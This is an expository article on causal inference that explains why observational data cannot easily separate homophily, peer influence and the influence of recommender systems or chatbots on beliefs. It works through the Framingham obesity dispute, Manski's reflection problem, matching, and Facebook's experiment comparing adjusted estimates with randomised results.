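# Separating algorithmic influence from homophily when measuring AI persuasion harms

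## Homophily, peer influence and algorithmic influence defined

Two people with similar social media feeds often hold similar beliefs, and this can happen in several ways. The posts may have changed what both of them think, or the software that picks the posts may have picked them based on what the two already thought. One of them may have persuaded the other, or they may be friends because they already agreed. Similar feeds and similar beliefs alone don't show which of these happened.

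*Homophily* is the tendency of similar people to form ties. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001) summarises it as "Similarity breeds connection" and applies it to marriage, friendship, work and advice. *Peer influence*, or contagion, is a causal effect of one person's belief or behaviour on that of someone connected to them. Friendship researchers call homophily selection and peer influence socialisation, for instance in *Homophily in friendship choice during an early life transition*. *Algorithmic influence* is the change in a person's beliefs that comes from what a ranking system or chatbot shows or tells them, compared with a stated alternative. The definition includes the alternative because the same feed can have a large effect compared with one alternative and none compared with another.

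### Two friends on a bridge

Parents sometimes ask a child whether he would jump off a bridge if his friend did. In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) suppose that a boy, Ian, answers yes about his friend Joey, and list his possible reasons. The table gives these reasons alongside a parallel case in which both friends believe a vaccine is dangerous.

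| Explanation | Why Ian would jump after Joey | Why Ian shares Joey's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Peer influence | Joey's example inspired him | Joey talked him into it |
| Homophily on the behaviour itself | They became friends over a shared fondness for jumping off bridges | They met in a group for people who already held the belief |
| Homophily on a recorded trait | They met in a thrill-seeking club with a public membership list | They met at a clinic protest and both list it on their profiles |
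| Latent homophily | They met through a love of roller-coasters; an unrecorded taste for thrills explains both the roller-coasters and the jumping | An unrecorded distrust of doctors drew them to the same forum and to the belief |
| Shared external cause | Both are on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940, and it is tearing itself apart | Both watched the same television report |

(Shalizi and Thomas also allow for a parasite that Joey passes to Ian and that suppresses the fear of falling. For beliefs, that case drops out.)

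They call homophily on the behaviour itself *manifest* and homophily on some other recorded trait *secondary*. Homophily is *latent* when the researcher has no record of the trait, so the same trait can be latent in one study and recorded in another. A researcher who has the club's membership list can compare members with members, but nobody keeps a list of people who like thrills.

Timing does not always show whether one friend influenced another, even though influence has to run from the person who changes first to the person who changes later. In *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, Ogburn (2017) gives the example of Pat and Lee, who meet at college and bond because both were competitive runners until recent injuries stopped them. Pat soon gains weight, and Lee does too some months later. To an observer who didn't know about the injuries, Pat's weight gain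 would appear to have caused Lee's, when the injuries had led to both the friendship and the weight gain. The order is misleading in the same way in Ogburn's example of a shared environment. Cam and Sam live in a neighbourhood where fast food restaurants replace the grocery store and the gym. Cam gives in to the fast food at once, while Sam holds out until winter.

Homophily can arise even when no one prefers similar people. Shalizi and McFowland (2016), in *Estimating Causal Peer Influence in Homophilous Social Networks by Inferring Latent Locations*, note that people may end up with partners like themselves because others have already claimed the more desirable ones. Homophily also affects which ties last. If people unfollow those they quarrel with, for example, the remaining ties tend to join people who agree. Noel and Nyhan's *The “Unfriending” Problem* (2010) used simulations to test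 a statistical model behind several well-known claims of contagion. The model overstated peer influence when friendships ended at a non-negligible rate and similar friends were likelier to stay together.

### What a recommender or a chatbot adds

A recommender system is software that selects and orders content or suggested contacts for each user. It chooses content based on the user's inferred tastes. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists a user's interests and past engagement with similar content among the signals used in its predictions. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* describes a model in the code that X released in January 2026, which uses each user's history of likes, replies and shares to rank posts by the predicted probability of engagement.

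Suppose Ian distrusts doctors and his clicks reflect this. His distrust will shape both his feed and what he believes about vaccines next year, so the two will match even if no post ever influenced him. This is the same pattern as latent homophily, with the feed in Joey's place.

No one records why Pat took to Lee, but a platform can record what went into its ranking. That record can help researchers account for what steered a user's *exposure* (what the system shows or tells a person, as distinct from what the person comes to believe). Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025) argue in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* that platforms often lose this advantage, because common practices such as feature engineering, A/B testing and splitting a system into modules lead engineers to ignore information they have recorded. The resulting bias is much the same as if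 they had never had the information.

A platform's picture of a user can also be wrong. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a field experiment that tracked recommendations of celebrity content, separates the platform's learned representation of a user from the user's latent preference. A researcher who compares users with identical platform profiles may therefore still be comparing people with different tastes. The experiment could not measure the gap between representation and preference directly, so it used the platform's earlier recommendations as a stand-in.

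Recommenders suggest people as well as posts. According to Meta's *Facebook People You May Know AI system* (2024), the system draws candidates from sources such as friends of friends and members of shared groups, then orders them by how likely the user is to engage with each. *A Survey of Link Recommendation for Social Networks* (2015) identifies homophily as the theoretical foundation of a number of such methods. These systems can connect similar people who were not looking for each other. If Facebook suggests Joey to Ian and Joey then talks Ian out of a vaccination, the change is peer influence. It is also algorithmic influence, compared with a Facebook that makes no suggestions. A study that measures the effects of friends and the algorithm separately has to decide how to classify such cases.

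The posts may also change users' minds. *When Algorithms Mirror Minds* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which recommendations shape what users see and prefer, while users' reactions guide the next recommendations. Earlier recommendations may therefore have partly shaped the preferences that a study records. A researcher who treats those preferences as fixed traits will attribute some of the algorithm's influence to the users themselves.

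With a chatbot, by contrast, the user starts the exchange, picks the subject and often supplies the terms. Someone who asks why vaccines are dangerous gives the chatbot different information from someone who asks whether they are safe. If the first person comes away more worried than the second, the chatbot's answers may have caused the difference, or the first person may have been more worried before asking. People who never ask a chatbot about vaccines probably differ from both.

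### A vocabulary for causes

An effect is usually defined using *potential outcomes*, the results that would follow from each possible action. *Causal evidence in health decision making* gives the example of putting an ice pack on a sports injury. The effect of the ice is the difference between the person's swelling tomorrow with the ice and without it, but nobody can observe both. Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, conclude that the effect on a single individual generally cannot be determined, and they turn to the average effect over a population.

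In symbols, write A = 1 for people whose feeds carry many posts against a vaccine and A = 0 for everyone else. Y is distrust of the vaccine on a scale from 0 to 100. Y(1) is a person's distrust with the posts, Y(0) the same person's distrust without them, and E[ · | A = 1] an average over the exposed group. Then

E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A = 1] + (E[Y(0) | A = 1] − E[Y(0) | A = 0]).

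The left side is the observable gap between people who saw the posts and people who didn't. The right side is the sum of the posts' effect on those who saw them and the gap that would have existed anyway. In an invented example, the exposed group averages 70, the others average 50, and the exposed group would have averaged 66 without the posts. The posts then account for 4 points of the 20-point gap, and the other 16 would have existed anyway. The data contain the 70 and the 50 but not the 66.

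A *confounder* is a common cause of exposure and outcome that makes them correlate even if the exposure has no effect on the outcome. In Hernán and Robins's example, people who carry a cigarette lighter get lung cancer more often because smokers carry lighters and smoking causes cancer. The correlation disappears among non-smokers.

A *causal graph* shows causal claims as arrows between variables. In the lighter example, one arrow runs from smoking to carrying a lighter and another from smoking to lung cancer. Leaving out an arrow from carrying a lighter to lung cancer is also a claim, that carrying a lighter doesn't cause cancer. Standard causal graphs don't allow loops, because nothing can cause itself, so a feedback loop between feed and belief has to be spread out over time. For example, Monday's belief affects Tuesday's feed, which affects Wednesday's belief.

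A *collider* is a common effect of two variables. The teaching notes *Covariates* give an example from the sociologists Elwert and Winship. If talent and beauty are unrelated, and either one helps an actor succeed in Hollywood, the two will still be related among successful actors, because a successful actor without talent must have relied on beauty. Selecting on success, the common effect, creates the correlation. Ogburn points out that a friendship is also a collider, since the traits of both friends bring it about. Any study that looks only at pairs of friends has already selected on that collider.

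An *estimand* is the exact causal quantity that a study sets out to measure, including its comparison and its population. To make the question "Does coffee keep people awake?" precise, a study could define its estimand as how much longer, on average, adults in one town would take to fall asleep after two cups of coffee at six in the evening instead of two cups of decaf. If forty volunteers yield a figure of fourteen minutes, that figure is an estimate. A larger sample would usually bring it closer to the average for the town, provided that nothing else was biasing it.

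*Identification* concerns whether the available kind of data could ever yield the estimand, however large the sample. If a household always turns on the heating and shuts the windows at the same moment, a thousand evenings of thermometer readings will not show how much of the warmth came from the heating, because very different answers fit the same readings. More generally, Shalizi and Thomas define a quantity as identifiable only if any two processes that differ in it would also produce different data.

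### The effect compared with what

*Causal inference based on counterfactuals* defines a causal effect as the effect of one treatment level versus another, in a given individual at a given time. The phrase "the effect of the algorithm" specifies only one level. Suppose that a user scores 60 on the distrust scale after a month with an engagement-ranked feed. The score would have been 57 with a chronological feed, 60 with another platform's engagement-based ranking, and 50 with no platform at all. It is therefore correct to say that the algorithm's effect on this user is 3 points compared with the chronological feed, zero compared with the other ranking, or 10 points compared with no platform. A regulator considering a chronological default needs the 3-point figure, an engineer choosing between rankings needs the zero, and a school considering a ban on the platform needs the 10-point figure.

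Even a named alternative can be too vague. Hernán and Robins say that a study of exercise should specify how people would otherwise spend the time, for example rehearsing with a band or watching television. "No platform" has the same problem, because people might spend those hours sleeping or watching a partisan television channel. Hernán and Robins also imagine a man who gains 20 kilograms in two parallel worlds, by exercising less in one and by eating more in the other. He has a fatal heart attack at 49 only in the world where he exercises less, so the effect of "gaining 20 kilograms" depends on how he gains the weight. Similarly, the effect of "seeing less political content" depends on what replaces it, which might be sport or posts from relatives.

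The system under study also changes over time. Meta notes that the models behind its contact suggestions, and the signals they use, change frequently. Two experiments a year apart could follow the same protocol, both replacing "the algorithm" with a chronological feed, and yet measure the effects of different algorithms. Hernán and Robins describe a similar problem in surgery. Two trials with identical written protocols can give different death rates if only one of them matches high-risk patients with experienced surgeons.

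*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) defines its estimand by comparing an item the user saw with another the same algorithm could have shown instead, averaged over users and such pairs. This gives the effect of increasing a feature as the deployed algorithm delivers it, along with whatever else tends to accompany that feature. If angry posts on a platform also tend to be short, the measured effect of anger includes some effect of brevity. A platform deciding whether to promote angry posts would want this combined effect, but a psychologist studying anger would want to separate the two.

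For a chatbot, the alternative might be a search engine, no conversation, or a neutral chatbot. "Neutral" also needs to be defined, because a chatbot that presents the arguments on each side could leave a person with different beliefs from one that declines to discuss the subject.

Ogburn defines peer influence as how much a person's later outcome would differ if a friend's earlier outcome had taken one value instead of another. But if Alex is friends with both Andy and Ari, Andy's effect on Alex is not well defined unless we also specify what Ari was doing.

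### Why it matters which explanation is true

Shalizi and Thomas observe that if there is any contagion between the two friends, stopping Joey from jumping off the bridge will also tend to stop Ian. If there is none, Ian's decision does not depend on whether Joey jumps. The same reasoning applies to feeds. Suppose a platform stops recommending anti-vaccine posts to people like Ian. If the posts were increasing their distrust, they will become less distrustful than they would have been. If an existing distrust of doctors led them both to see the posts and to hold the belief, their feeds will change but their beliefs will not, and some of them may look for the posts elsewhere.

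A company can also make the opposite mistake. If it attributes every resemblance between feeds and beliefs to its users' own tastes, it will leave in place any influence the feed does have. Shalizi and Thomas proved that, when latent homophily may be present, observational data cannot in general separate it from contagion. A regulator therefore cannot predict the effect of a new ranking rule from a correlation between feeds and beliefs alone. Measuring the size of a change in belief also does not show whether the change is harmful.

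Switching off the algorithm may not undo the influence it has already had. Someone persuaded by a year of posts may stay persuaded after the posts stop, and may by then have friends who hold the same view. The effect of never having shown the posts is therefore a different estimand from the effect of withdrawing them now. The first matters for judging responsibility for what has already happened, and the second for predicting what a policy change would achieve.

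## Why observational data alone cannot separate them

Shalizi and Thomas base their proof on three assumptions about people like Ian and Joey. First, unrecorded traits, such as a taste for thrills, affect who becomes friends with whom. Second, the same traits affect what people do. Third, Joey's earlier behaviour can directly affect Ian's later behaviour only if the two are connected. Under these assumptions, Joey may or may not influence Ian, and the proof addresses whether someone who only watches the two of them could find out.

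### How selecting friends creates a correlation

Even if Joey has no influence on Ian, the causal graph contains a route between their behaviour:

Joey jumped last year ← Joey's taste for thrills → friendship ← Ian's taste for thrills → Ian jumps this year

The friendship is the collider on this route. Two people picked at random have unrelated tastes for thrills, but friends tend to have similar ones. Joey's jump is evidence that he likes thrills, which is evidence that his friend Ian does too. Ian is therefore more likely to jump, given that Joey did.

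A made-up example shows how large the resulting correlation can be. Half of all people like thrills and have an 80% chance of jumping in any given year, while the other half have a 20% chance. People befriend only those who share their taste, and nobody influences anybody. If Ian and Joey are strangers, Ian's chance of jumping is 50% whether or not Joey jumped last year. If they are friends, Ian's chance is 68% when Joey jumped last year and 32% when he didn't. A researcher would find the same two percentages in a world where everyone had the same taste for thrills and a friend's jump raised a person's chance of jumping from 32% to 68%.

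### Why the usual remedies fail

Controlling for what both people did earlier, as researchers often do, doesn't fully account for a shared taste, because one year's behaviour is a poor record of it. Suppose the researcher keeps only the pairs in which Ian didn't jump off the bridge last year. Ian now jumps in 50% of the pairs in which Joey jumped last year and in 24% of the others, even though neither influences the other. Joey's jump adds information about their shared taste that Ian's own past didn't reveal.

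Several more years of records would narrow this gap, because the tastes in the example never change and always act in the same way. But real traits can affect both where people start and how they change. Ogburn notes that matching Pat and Lee on their earlier weight would not have removed the effect of their injuries.

Assuming that every relationship is linear doesn't help either. In a linear model with standardized variables, the misleading coefficient on Joey's behaviour is the product of three strengths: the link between Joey's taste and his behaviour, the link between the two friends' tastes, and the link between Ian's taste and his behaviour. For example, strengths of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6 give a coefficient of 0.18 with no contagion at all. Shalizi and Thomas point out that because nobody has measured the tastes, some combination of strengths could account for any coefficient the researcher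 finds.

Adding a third person, such as a friend of Ian's who has never met Joey, does not remove the route between Ian and Joey. A third person helps only with a further assumption. Shalizi and Thomas cite Elwert and Christakis, who compared wives with ex-wives to study the widowhood effect, the rise in a person's risk of death after a spouse dies. The comparison depends on assuming that a man resembles his ex-wife as much as his wife, and that only his wife's death affects him. If both hold, the association between an ex-wife's death and his own risk measures homophily, and any stronger association for wives suggests influence.

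Researchers could separate influence from homophily if they recorded either every part of the trait that affects the behaviour or every part that affects friendship. A questionnaire would provide the first record if it captured all the ways in which a taste for thrills leads people to jump. The second would be possible if, say, a college paired roommates using only their answers to a form and kept the forms. Either record blocks the route through the trait between the two friends' behaviour, and matching people on recorded traits depends on having one of them. Judging whether a dataset contains such a record requires knowledge of the subject, and Shalizi and Thomas knew of no statistical test that could establish it for a network.

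They also sketch a way to avoid selecting on friendship. The researcher randomly splits everyone into two halves, uses last year's behaviour in one half to predict this year's in the other, and averages the results over many splits. Under their assumptions, the prediction works only if there is contagion. But most random pairs of people are unconnected, so the test would have little power to detect a real effect. The test also fails if Joey's traits affect Ian by some path other than Joey's recorded behaviour, for example if Joey's daring talk emboldens Ian although Joey never jumps.

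### The obesity study

The best-known dispute over this problem concerns body weight. Staff of the Framingham Heart Study, which began following residents of a Massachusetts town in 1948, kept lists of participants' relatives and close friends so they could find participants for the next examination. Christakis and Fowler (2007), in *The Spread of Obesity in a Large Social Network over 32 Years*, used these lists to build a network of 12,067 people with repeated weight measurements from 1971 to 2003. They focused on 5,124 of them, 45% of whom had a friend in the study.

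Their regression predicted whether a person was obese at one examination from the person's age, sex, education and obesity at the previous examination, and from a friend's obesity at both examinations. A person's chance of becoming obese was 57% higher if a friend became obese in the same interval. The increase was 40% for siblings and 37% for spouses, and the regression showed no effect for immediate neighbours.

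Christakis and Fowler controlled for the friend's earlier obesity to account for homophily. This deals with people who choose friends of similar weight, but not with people who choose friends for some other reason that later affects their weight. The same adjustment fails in the bridge example. Among pairs of friends in which neither jumped last year, Ian jumps this year in 32% of the pairs in which Joey jumps this year and in 21% of the rest. Ian is therefore about 50% more likely to jump if Joey does, even though neither influences the other. Christakis and Fowler acknowledged in *Social Contagion Theory* (2011), a reply to their critics, that the model assumes no homophily beyond the traits it includes.

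*The “Unfriending” Problem* raised the separate concern that friendships may end selectively. Christakis and Fowler answered that friendships in Framingham changed too little for this to cause much bias. Ogburn shows that people in a network provide less independent information than the same number of strangers, because their outcomes are correlated, so a researcher who ignores this will report too narrow a margin of error.

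### The argument from one-way friendships

Christakis and Fowler had a further argument for influence. Participants named their friends, and some of those friends did not name them back. If a new fast food restaurant made both friends fat, it shouldn't matter who had named whom. If friends influence each other, it should matter, because people probably care more about someone they consider a friend than about someone who only considers them one. The table gives Christakis and Fowler's estimates, with the last row as reported in *The Spread of Evidence-Poor Medicine via Flawed Social-Network Analysis* (Lyons, 2010).

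| Who named whom | Rise in a person's risk of obesity if the other became obese | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Each named the other | 171% | 59% to 326% |
| Only the person at risk named the other | 57% | 6% to 123% |
| Only the other named the person at risk | 13% | −28% to 68% |

Lyons objected that the two one-way figures, 57% and 13%, are too imprecise to tell apart, since each lies inside the other's confidence interval. Christakis and Fowler had treated the 13% as zero because it was not statistically significant.

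They replied that the same order recurs for many behaviours and in more than one dataset. For instance, *Estimating peer effects on health in social networks* (Fowler and Christakis, 2008) analysed Add Health, a survey that followed American adolescents into adulthood. An extra point of body-mass index in a named friend was associated with an extra 0.033 points in the person who had named that friend, compared with 0.002 points in the opposite direction. However, each estimate has a standard error of 0.014. If the two are independent, the difference between them is about 1.6 times its standard error, short of the usual significance threshold of about two.

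A consistent order would still be weak evidence of influence, because homophily can produce it too. Ogburn imagines that Pat names Lee as a friend because Lee is the only other injured runner Pat knows. Lee attends a support group for injured runners and names Lou, who has exactly the same injury. Lee is the person most like Pat, but Lou is more like Lee than Pat is. When people choose friends this way, they tend to resemble the people they name more than the people who name them, and they resemble friends who name them back most of all. Lyons argues that a shared environment produces the same order. If so, finding the order again in other data adds little, since influence, homophily and a shared environment all predict it.

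Shalizi and Thomas tested the argument on simulated networks of 400 people in which nobody influenced anybody. Each person had a hidden trait between 0 and 1, and people with similar values were more likely to know each other. Each person named one acquaintance as a friend, favoring people near the middle of the range. The outcome started as a curved function of the trait, then grew faster in people with higher trait values. In about 77% of 5,000 simulations, the regression coefficient was larger for the friend a person had named than for someone who had named that person. If the comparison were a sound test for influence, this would have happened in about 50%.

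The simulation relies on two conditions. People who get named must differ systematically in the hidden trait from the people who name them, and the trait's relationship to the outcome must vary across the trait's range. Christakis and Fowler answered that these conditions are unlikely to hold to a large extent in real societies. They may be right about Framingham, but nobody can check these conditions for a trait that wasn't measured, and the one-way comparison was supposed to be useful because it didn't require such knowledge.

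They also pointed out that the association between friends was as strong in the most distant sixth of pairs, who lived 471 miles apart on average, as among those who lived nearby. This counts against a local restaurant or gym as the explanation, but not against homophily, since people who became friends over a shared trait keep the trait when one of them moves away. Lyons thought the finding pointed to homophily as the main explanation.

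### Acne, headaches and height

*Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches* (Cohen-Cole and Fletcher, 2008) tested standard regressions on traits where no social effect should appear, using data on between 4,300 and 5,400 adolescents from the Add Health survey. The odds of acne were 1.62 times as high for adolescents whose friend had acne, and the odds of headaches were 1.47 times as high for those whose friend had headaches. Each extra centimetre in a friend's height was associated with an extra 0.18 centimetres in the adolescent's own height. After controls for the adolescents' environment were added, all three associations shrank and lost statistical significance.

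Christakis and Fowler pointed out that the acne and headache results were not significant at the 5% level even before those controls, and the published intervals (0.91 to 2.89 and 0.93 to 2.33) confirm this. They also argued that all three outcomes might spread a little. The adolescents reported their own symptoms, and a friend who complains of headaches may make it easier for them to complain too, or may recommend a pill that works. Friends who smoke or exercise together might affect each other's growth.

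This is reasonable for headaches but much less convincing for height, where the interval (0.15 to 0.26) is far from zero and the supposed influence is large. A more natural explanation is that adolescents befriend others at a similar stage of growth, or that friends grow up in similar conditions. So the method can produce an apparent contagion effect where there is probably little or none. The obesity result could still be true. Christakis and Fowler cite a sensitivity analysis by VanderWeele, who found that the obesity result was reasonably robust to hidden confounding, but that such confounding could easily explain the results for acne, headaches and height.

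In a separate paper on obesity in Add Health, Cohen-Cole and Fletcher concluded that the data did not support contagion. Fowler and Christakis replied that the critics had not ruled contagion out, because the Framingham estimates fell inside the confidence intervals of all five of the critics' models. They also said the critics had treated adolescent friendships as permanent, which would dilute any real influence by counting former friends. In Fowler and Christakis's own analysis, controlling for trends in each school left the estimate at 0.033. This is some evidence against a shared school environment as the cause, but it doesn't address the possibility that friends within a school chose each other for unrecorded reasons.

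The two sides disagree most about how to treat an assumption that nobody can test. Christakis and Fowler reject as "nihilistic" the view that observational data can't support causal claims, and they note that no one needed a randomised trial to learn that jumping out of a plane without a parachute is deadly. But nearly everyone who does so dies, and no hidden trait would have killed them at that moment if they had stayed on board. A hidden trait could explain a 57% increase with an interval that starts at 6%. Christakis and Fowler also cite Iwashyna and colleagues, who simulated people choosing friends on an unobserved trait related to the outcome and found that the regression still detected influence accurately. The method therefore works under some conditions, but Shalizi and Thomas had shown that it fails under others, and data on friends' weights don't show which conditions held in Framingham.

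### The reflection problem

Economists studying groups met a related difficulty. In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, Manski (1993) asked whether a researcher can tell from observed behaviour whether a group's average behaviour influences its members. He called this the *reflection problem*. Someone who knows nothing about mirrors, and sees a person and their mirror image move at almost the same moment, can't tell which is causing the other to move.

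Suppose that members of online forums differ in how many bad experiences they have had with doctors, *z*, and in how much they distrust vaccines, *y*. A member's distrust may depend on the forum's average distrust, on its average number of bad experiences (which members hear about from each other) and on the member's own:

y = a + b × (average y) + c × (average z) + d × z

Here *b* is the influence of other members' distrust and *c* is the influence of their experiences. Averaging both sides over a forum gives average y = [a + (c + d) × (average z)] / (1 − b). The average distrust is therefore completely determined by the average number of bad experiences, and substituting it back gives

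y = a/(1 − b) + [(c + bd)/(1 − b)] × (average z) + d × z.

A researcher can estimate *d* and the combination (c + bd)/(1 − b), but not *b* and *c* separately. If d = 1, the combination equals 1 both when b = 0.5 and c = 0 and when b = 0 and c = 1. Members pass distrust to each other in the first case but not in the second. A campaign that directly lowered every member's distrust by one point would lower the average by two points if b = 0.5, because each member's change would also affect the others, but by only one point if b = 0.

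This problem does not depend on latent homophily and would remain even if members had joined forums at random. Data on individual ties can help, because Ian and Joey can then have different sets of friends with different averages. But researchers must then account again for why the friends chose each other. Manski also found that inference is impossible unless the researcher already knows who belongs to which group, which is often unclear on a social media platform. A user's group might be the people they follow, the people whose comments they read, or everyone who receives the same viral post.

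### When contagion makes a trait look like a cause

The opposite mistake is to attribute an effect to a trait when other people caused it. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network in which each person had one of two fixed social types and was more likely to be connected to people of the same type. A coin flip decided which of two opinions each person started with, so opinion was initially unrelated to type. At each step, one random person adopted a random neighbour's opinion or, very rarely, its opposite.

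After 3,000 steps, a different opinion had become common in each social type. A regression of opinion on type gave statistically significant coefficients, although type had no effect on anyone's opinion. The association changed sign during one run. The deviations were much smaller in a network without homophily.

This matters for surveys that never mention social networks. If retired farmers distrust a vaccine more than young office workers do, the cause may be something about farming or age. Or an early rumour may have happened to reach a few farmers and spread because they mostly talk to other farmers. In that case, a researcher who attributes the difference to the farmers' values would expect the same distrust in farmers elsewhere, and might not find it.

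### A recommender in place of the friend

With a recommender system, the causal graph is simpler than with two friends. Write *taste* for everything about a user that affects both what they click on and what they will come to believe:

exposure ← past clicks ← taste → later belief

The question is whether exposure changes later belief. A user's taste confounds this effect because it influences both the feed and the belief, so the two are correlated across all users, including those with no friends on the platform. In the graph of Ian and Joey, by contrast, the correlation appears only when the researcher selects friends.

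Suppose a platform has two groups of 500 users. In the first group 60% hold a certain belief and in the second 20% do, regardless of what the platform shows them. The ranker has learned from their clicks, so it shows content that supports the belief to 80% of the first group and 20% of the second.

| | Shown the content | Not shown the content |
|---|---|---|
| Group with 60% believers | 400 users, 240 believers | 100 users, 60 believers |
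| Group with 20% believers | 100 users, 20 believers | 400 users, 80 believers |
| Both groups together | 500 users, 260 believers (52%) | 500 users, 140 believers (28%) |

Belief is 24 points higher among the exposed users, even though the content has had no effect. A researcher who can't see the groups has only the bottom row, which would look the same if there were no groups and the platform had shown the content to randomly chosen users, raising their belief from 28% to 52%. Removing the content would leave overall belief at 40% in the first situation and cut it to 28% in the second. Data on ten million users wouldn't distinguish the two situations, because it would give the same two percentages with smaller margins of error.

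Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Suppose that about 73% of one group and 17% of the other would hold the belief without the content, and that seeing it makes users in both groups 10 percentage points less likely to believe. With the same ranker, the bottom row is again 52% and 28%. The researcher would see more believers among exposed users than among unexposed users, even though the content reduced belief in both groups.

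If the researcher can see which group each person is in, the apparent effect in the table disappears, because 60% of the first group and 20% of the second hold the belief with or without the content. A platform might be able to make a similar adjustment by comparing users with the same click history, since it knows what data its ranker used. This is like recording every trait that affects friendship, and it works only if the ranker's records account for everything that links taste to exposure. Users also search for topics, follow accounts and decide how long to keep scrolling, and some of their reasons may affect their beliefs without appearing in the records. Outside researchers usually have even less of this information than the platform does.

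### How contact suggestions create similarity

Suppose a network has two groups of equal size, and 70% of each user's friends belong to the user's own group. If the platform suggests friends of friends at random, 58% of the suggestions will come from the user's own group (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 50% for random strangers. So even users who accept every suggestion will form more ties within their group than chance would produce. If users are twice as likely to accept someone from their own group as someone from the other, about 73% of the new ties will be within the group. A platform that ranks its suggestions by predicted engagement will probably learn this preference and suggest still more people from the same group.

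Contact suggestions can also come just as a belief is starting to change. A man might begin to doubt a vaccine, click on a few posts against it and join a group where people share more of them. The platform then suggests other members as contacts, and he accepts some. A year later he firmly opposes the vaccine. His new friends opposed it before he did, and he became more opposed after he met them, so the timing is consistent with contagion. But his doubts led to the friendships and might have grown without them. Controlling for his belief at the start of the year would not solve this problem if the survey recorded him as undecided, the same as people who were not developing doubts.

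When a platform connects people because they click on similar things, it will tend to show them similar posts too. If a ranking change then shows them all the same rumour, their beliefs may shift together even if they never message each other. A researcher who knew about the friendships but not the feeds could mistake this shared external cause for peer influence. Any persuasion between friends could also be missed by a researcher who knew only about the feeds.

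Even the platform's records don't show why Ian accepted Joey as a contact and ignored twenty other people. The ties therefore still depend partly on unrecorded traits, unless researchers can use random variation in which contacts the platform suggests.

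## Adjusting for recorded traits and bounding the remaining bias

Researchers who have only observational data can compare people who are alike in every recorded trait. This removes the part of the correlation between exposure and belief that those traits explain. Researchers can then calculate how strong the effects of unrecorded traits would have to be to explain the rest.

### Matching

In *matching*, a researcher pairs each exposed person with an unexposed person who has the same recorded traits, then compares their outcomes. The comparison is fair if no unrecorded trait affects both exposure and outcome. Matching also requires *positivity*, which means that every kind of person has some chance of being exposed and some chance of not being. Without it, some people have no possible match.

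Exact matches soon run out as traits are added, because even 46 two-valued traits have about 70 trillion combinations. Researchers therefore often match on the *propensity score*, a person's estimated probability of exposure given the recorded traits. Two people with the same score may differ in any particular trait, but these differences even out over many pairs, so the recorded traits no longer predict which of them was exposed.

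Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009), in *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks*, applied this idea to 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messaging network. They knew the day each user adopted a new mobile service and had 46 covariates describing users' behaviour, demographics and location. Exposure meant having a friend who had already adopted. They compared users who had such a friend with users who were equally likely to have one but didn't. They had to repeat the matching over time because a user with no adopter friends one week might have three the next.

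Aral and colleagues found that earlier methods overstated peer influence in this network by 300–700%, and that homophily explained more than half of the apparent contagion. But matching can only remove homophily on the traits it uses. If people who liked gadgets tended to befriend each other and to adopt the service, and the 46 covariates captured only part of that enthusiasm, the matched estimate still includes some homophily. Shalizi and McFowland therefore list this use of matching as invalid when homophily is latent.

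*Evidence for complex contagion models of social contagion from observational data* describes the study as an attempt to find an upper bound on influence. The matched estimate is an upper bound only if the unrecorded traits also make friends more alike. That is plausible for gadgets but less certain for feeds. Suppose a ranker shows doctors more anti-vaccine posts because they spend a long time arguing under them. A matched estimate that didn't account for the doctors' trust in vaccines would then understate how persuasive the posts are.

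The estimate of peer influence also depends on which traits are used for matching. Easley, Patacchini and colleagues (2020), in *Multidimensional diffusion processes in dynamic online networks*, studied a network in which many items were spreading at once. They used machine learning to infer people's preferences from their earlier adoptions, then matched people on those preferences. This reduced the estimated role of peer influence significantly more than matching on the earlier adoptions or on other observable characteristics.

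### Checking adjustment against an experiment

An estimate that falls after matching may still be wrong. To measure the remaining bias, researchers need to know the true effect, and *Bias and High-Dimensional Adjustment in Observational Studies of Peer Effects* (Eckles and Bakshy, 2021) uses a Facebook experiment to provide it.

For a small, randomly chosen percentage of pairs of a user and a web link, Facebook left out of the user's News Feed any story about a friend sharing that link, and recorded which stories it left out. The experiment therefore compared users who saw a friend share a link with users who would have seen it if Facebook had not left the story out. Eckles and Bakshy then replaced the experimental control group with users who had not been exposed even though Facebook had withheld nothing from them, as an observational study would have to do. They tried to recover the experimental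 result by adjusting for what Facebook knew about each user. The experiment contained 215 million observations and the substitute control group 660 million.

The more detailed figures in Eckles and Bakshy's 2017 preprint, which had slightly larger samples, show where the bias came from. Users who saw a friend share a link shared it themselves 0.130% of the time. When Facebook withheld the friend's story, users shared the link 0.019% of the time, so exposure made sharing 6.8 times as likely. But users who happened not to be exposed shared the link only 0.0046% of the time, because they were generally less interested in it. Using them as the control group gives a ratio of 28.5.

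| What the analysis adjusted for | Estimated ratio | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| Only which website the link came from | 28.5 | 320% |
| Also age and gender | 22.5 | 231% |
| Also number of friends and general activity on Facebook | 20.0 | 195% |
| Website, and past sharing from 3,703 other websites | 13.0 | 92% |
| Website, age, gender, and past sharing from the same website | 8.9 | 31% |
| All of these | 7.4 | 10% |
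| The experiment | 6.8 | |

Past sharing from the same website was by far the most useful information. Adjusting for it removed about 91% of the bias, and adding the thousands of other variables raised this to 97%, making the result statistically indistinguishable from the experiment's. Without it, adjusting for past sharing from the 3,703 other websites removed only about 71%. Age and gender, which many studies rely on, hardly helped.

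The naive analysis was much more accurate when the effect was expressed as a difference, estimating 0.126 percentage points against 0.111 in the experiment. Sharing without exposure is so rare that even a fourfold error in its rate barely changes the difference. Such an error would matter much more in a study of a belief that a quarter of unexposed people already hold.

This test measured sharing, not belief. People can share a story to mock it or believe one without sharing it. They also can't share a page they haven't seen, so part of the 6.8 may reflect friends telling each other that the page exists. The experiment measured the combined effect of discovering a link and seeing that a friend had endorsed it. Researchers studying beliefs would be more interested in what happens after someone reads the page.

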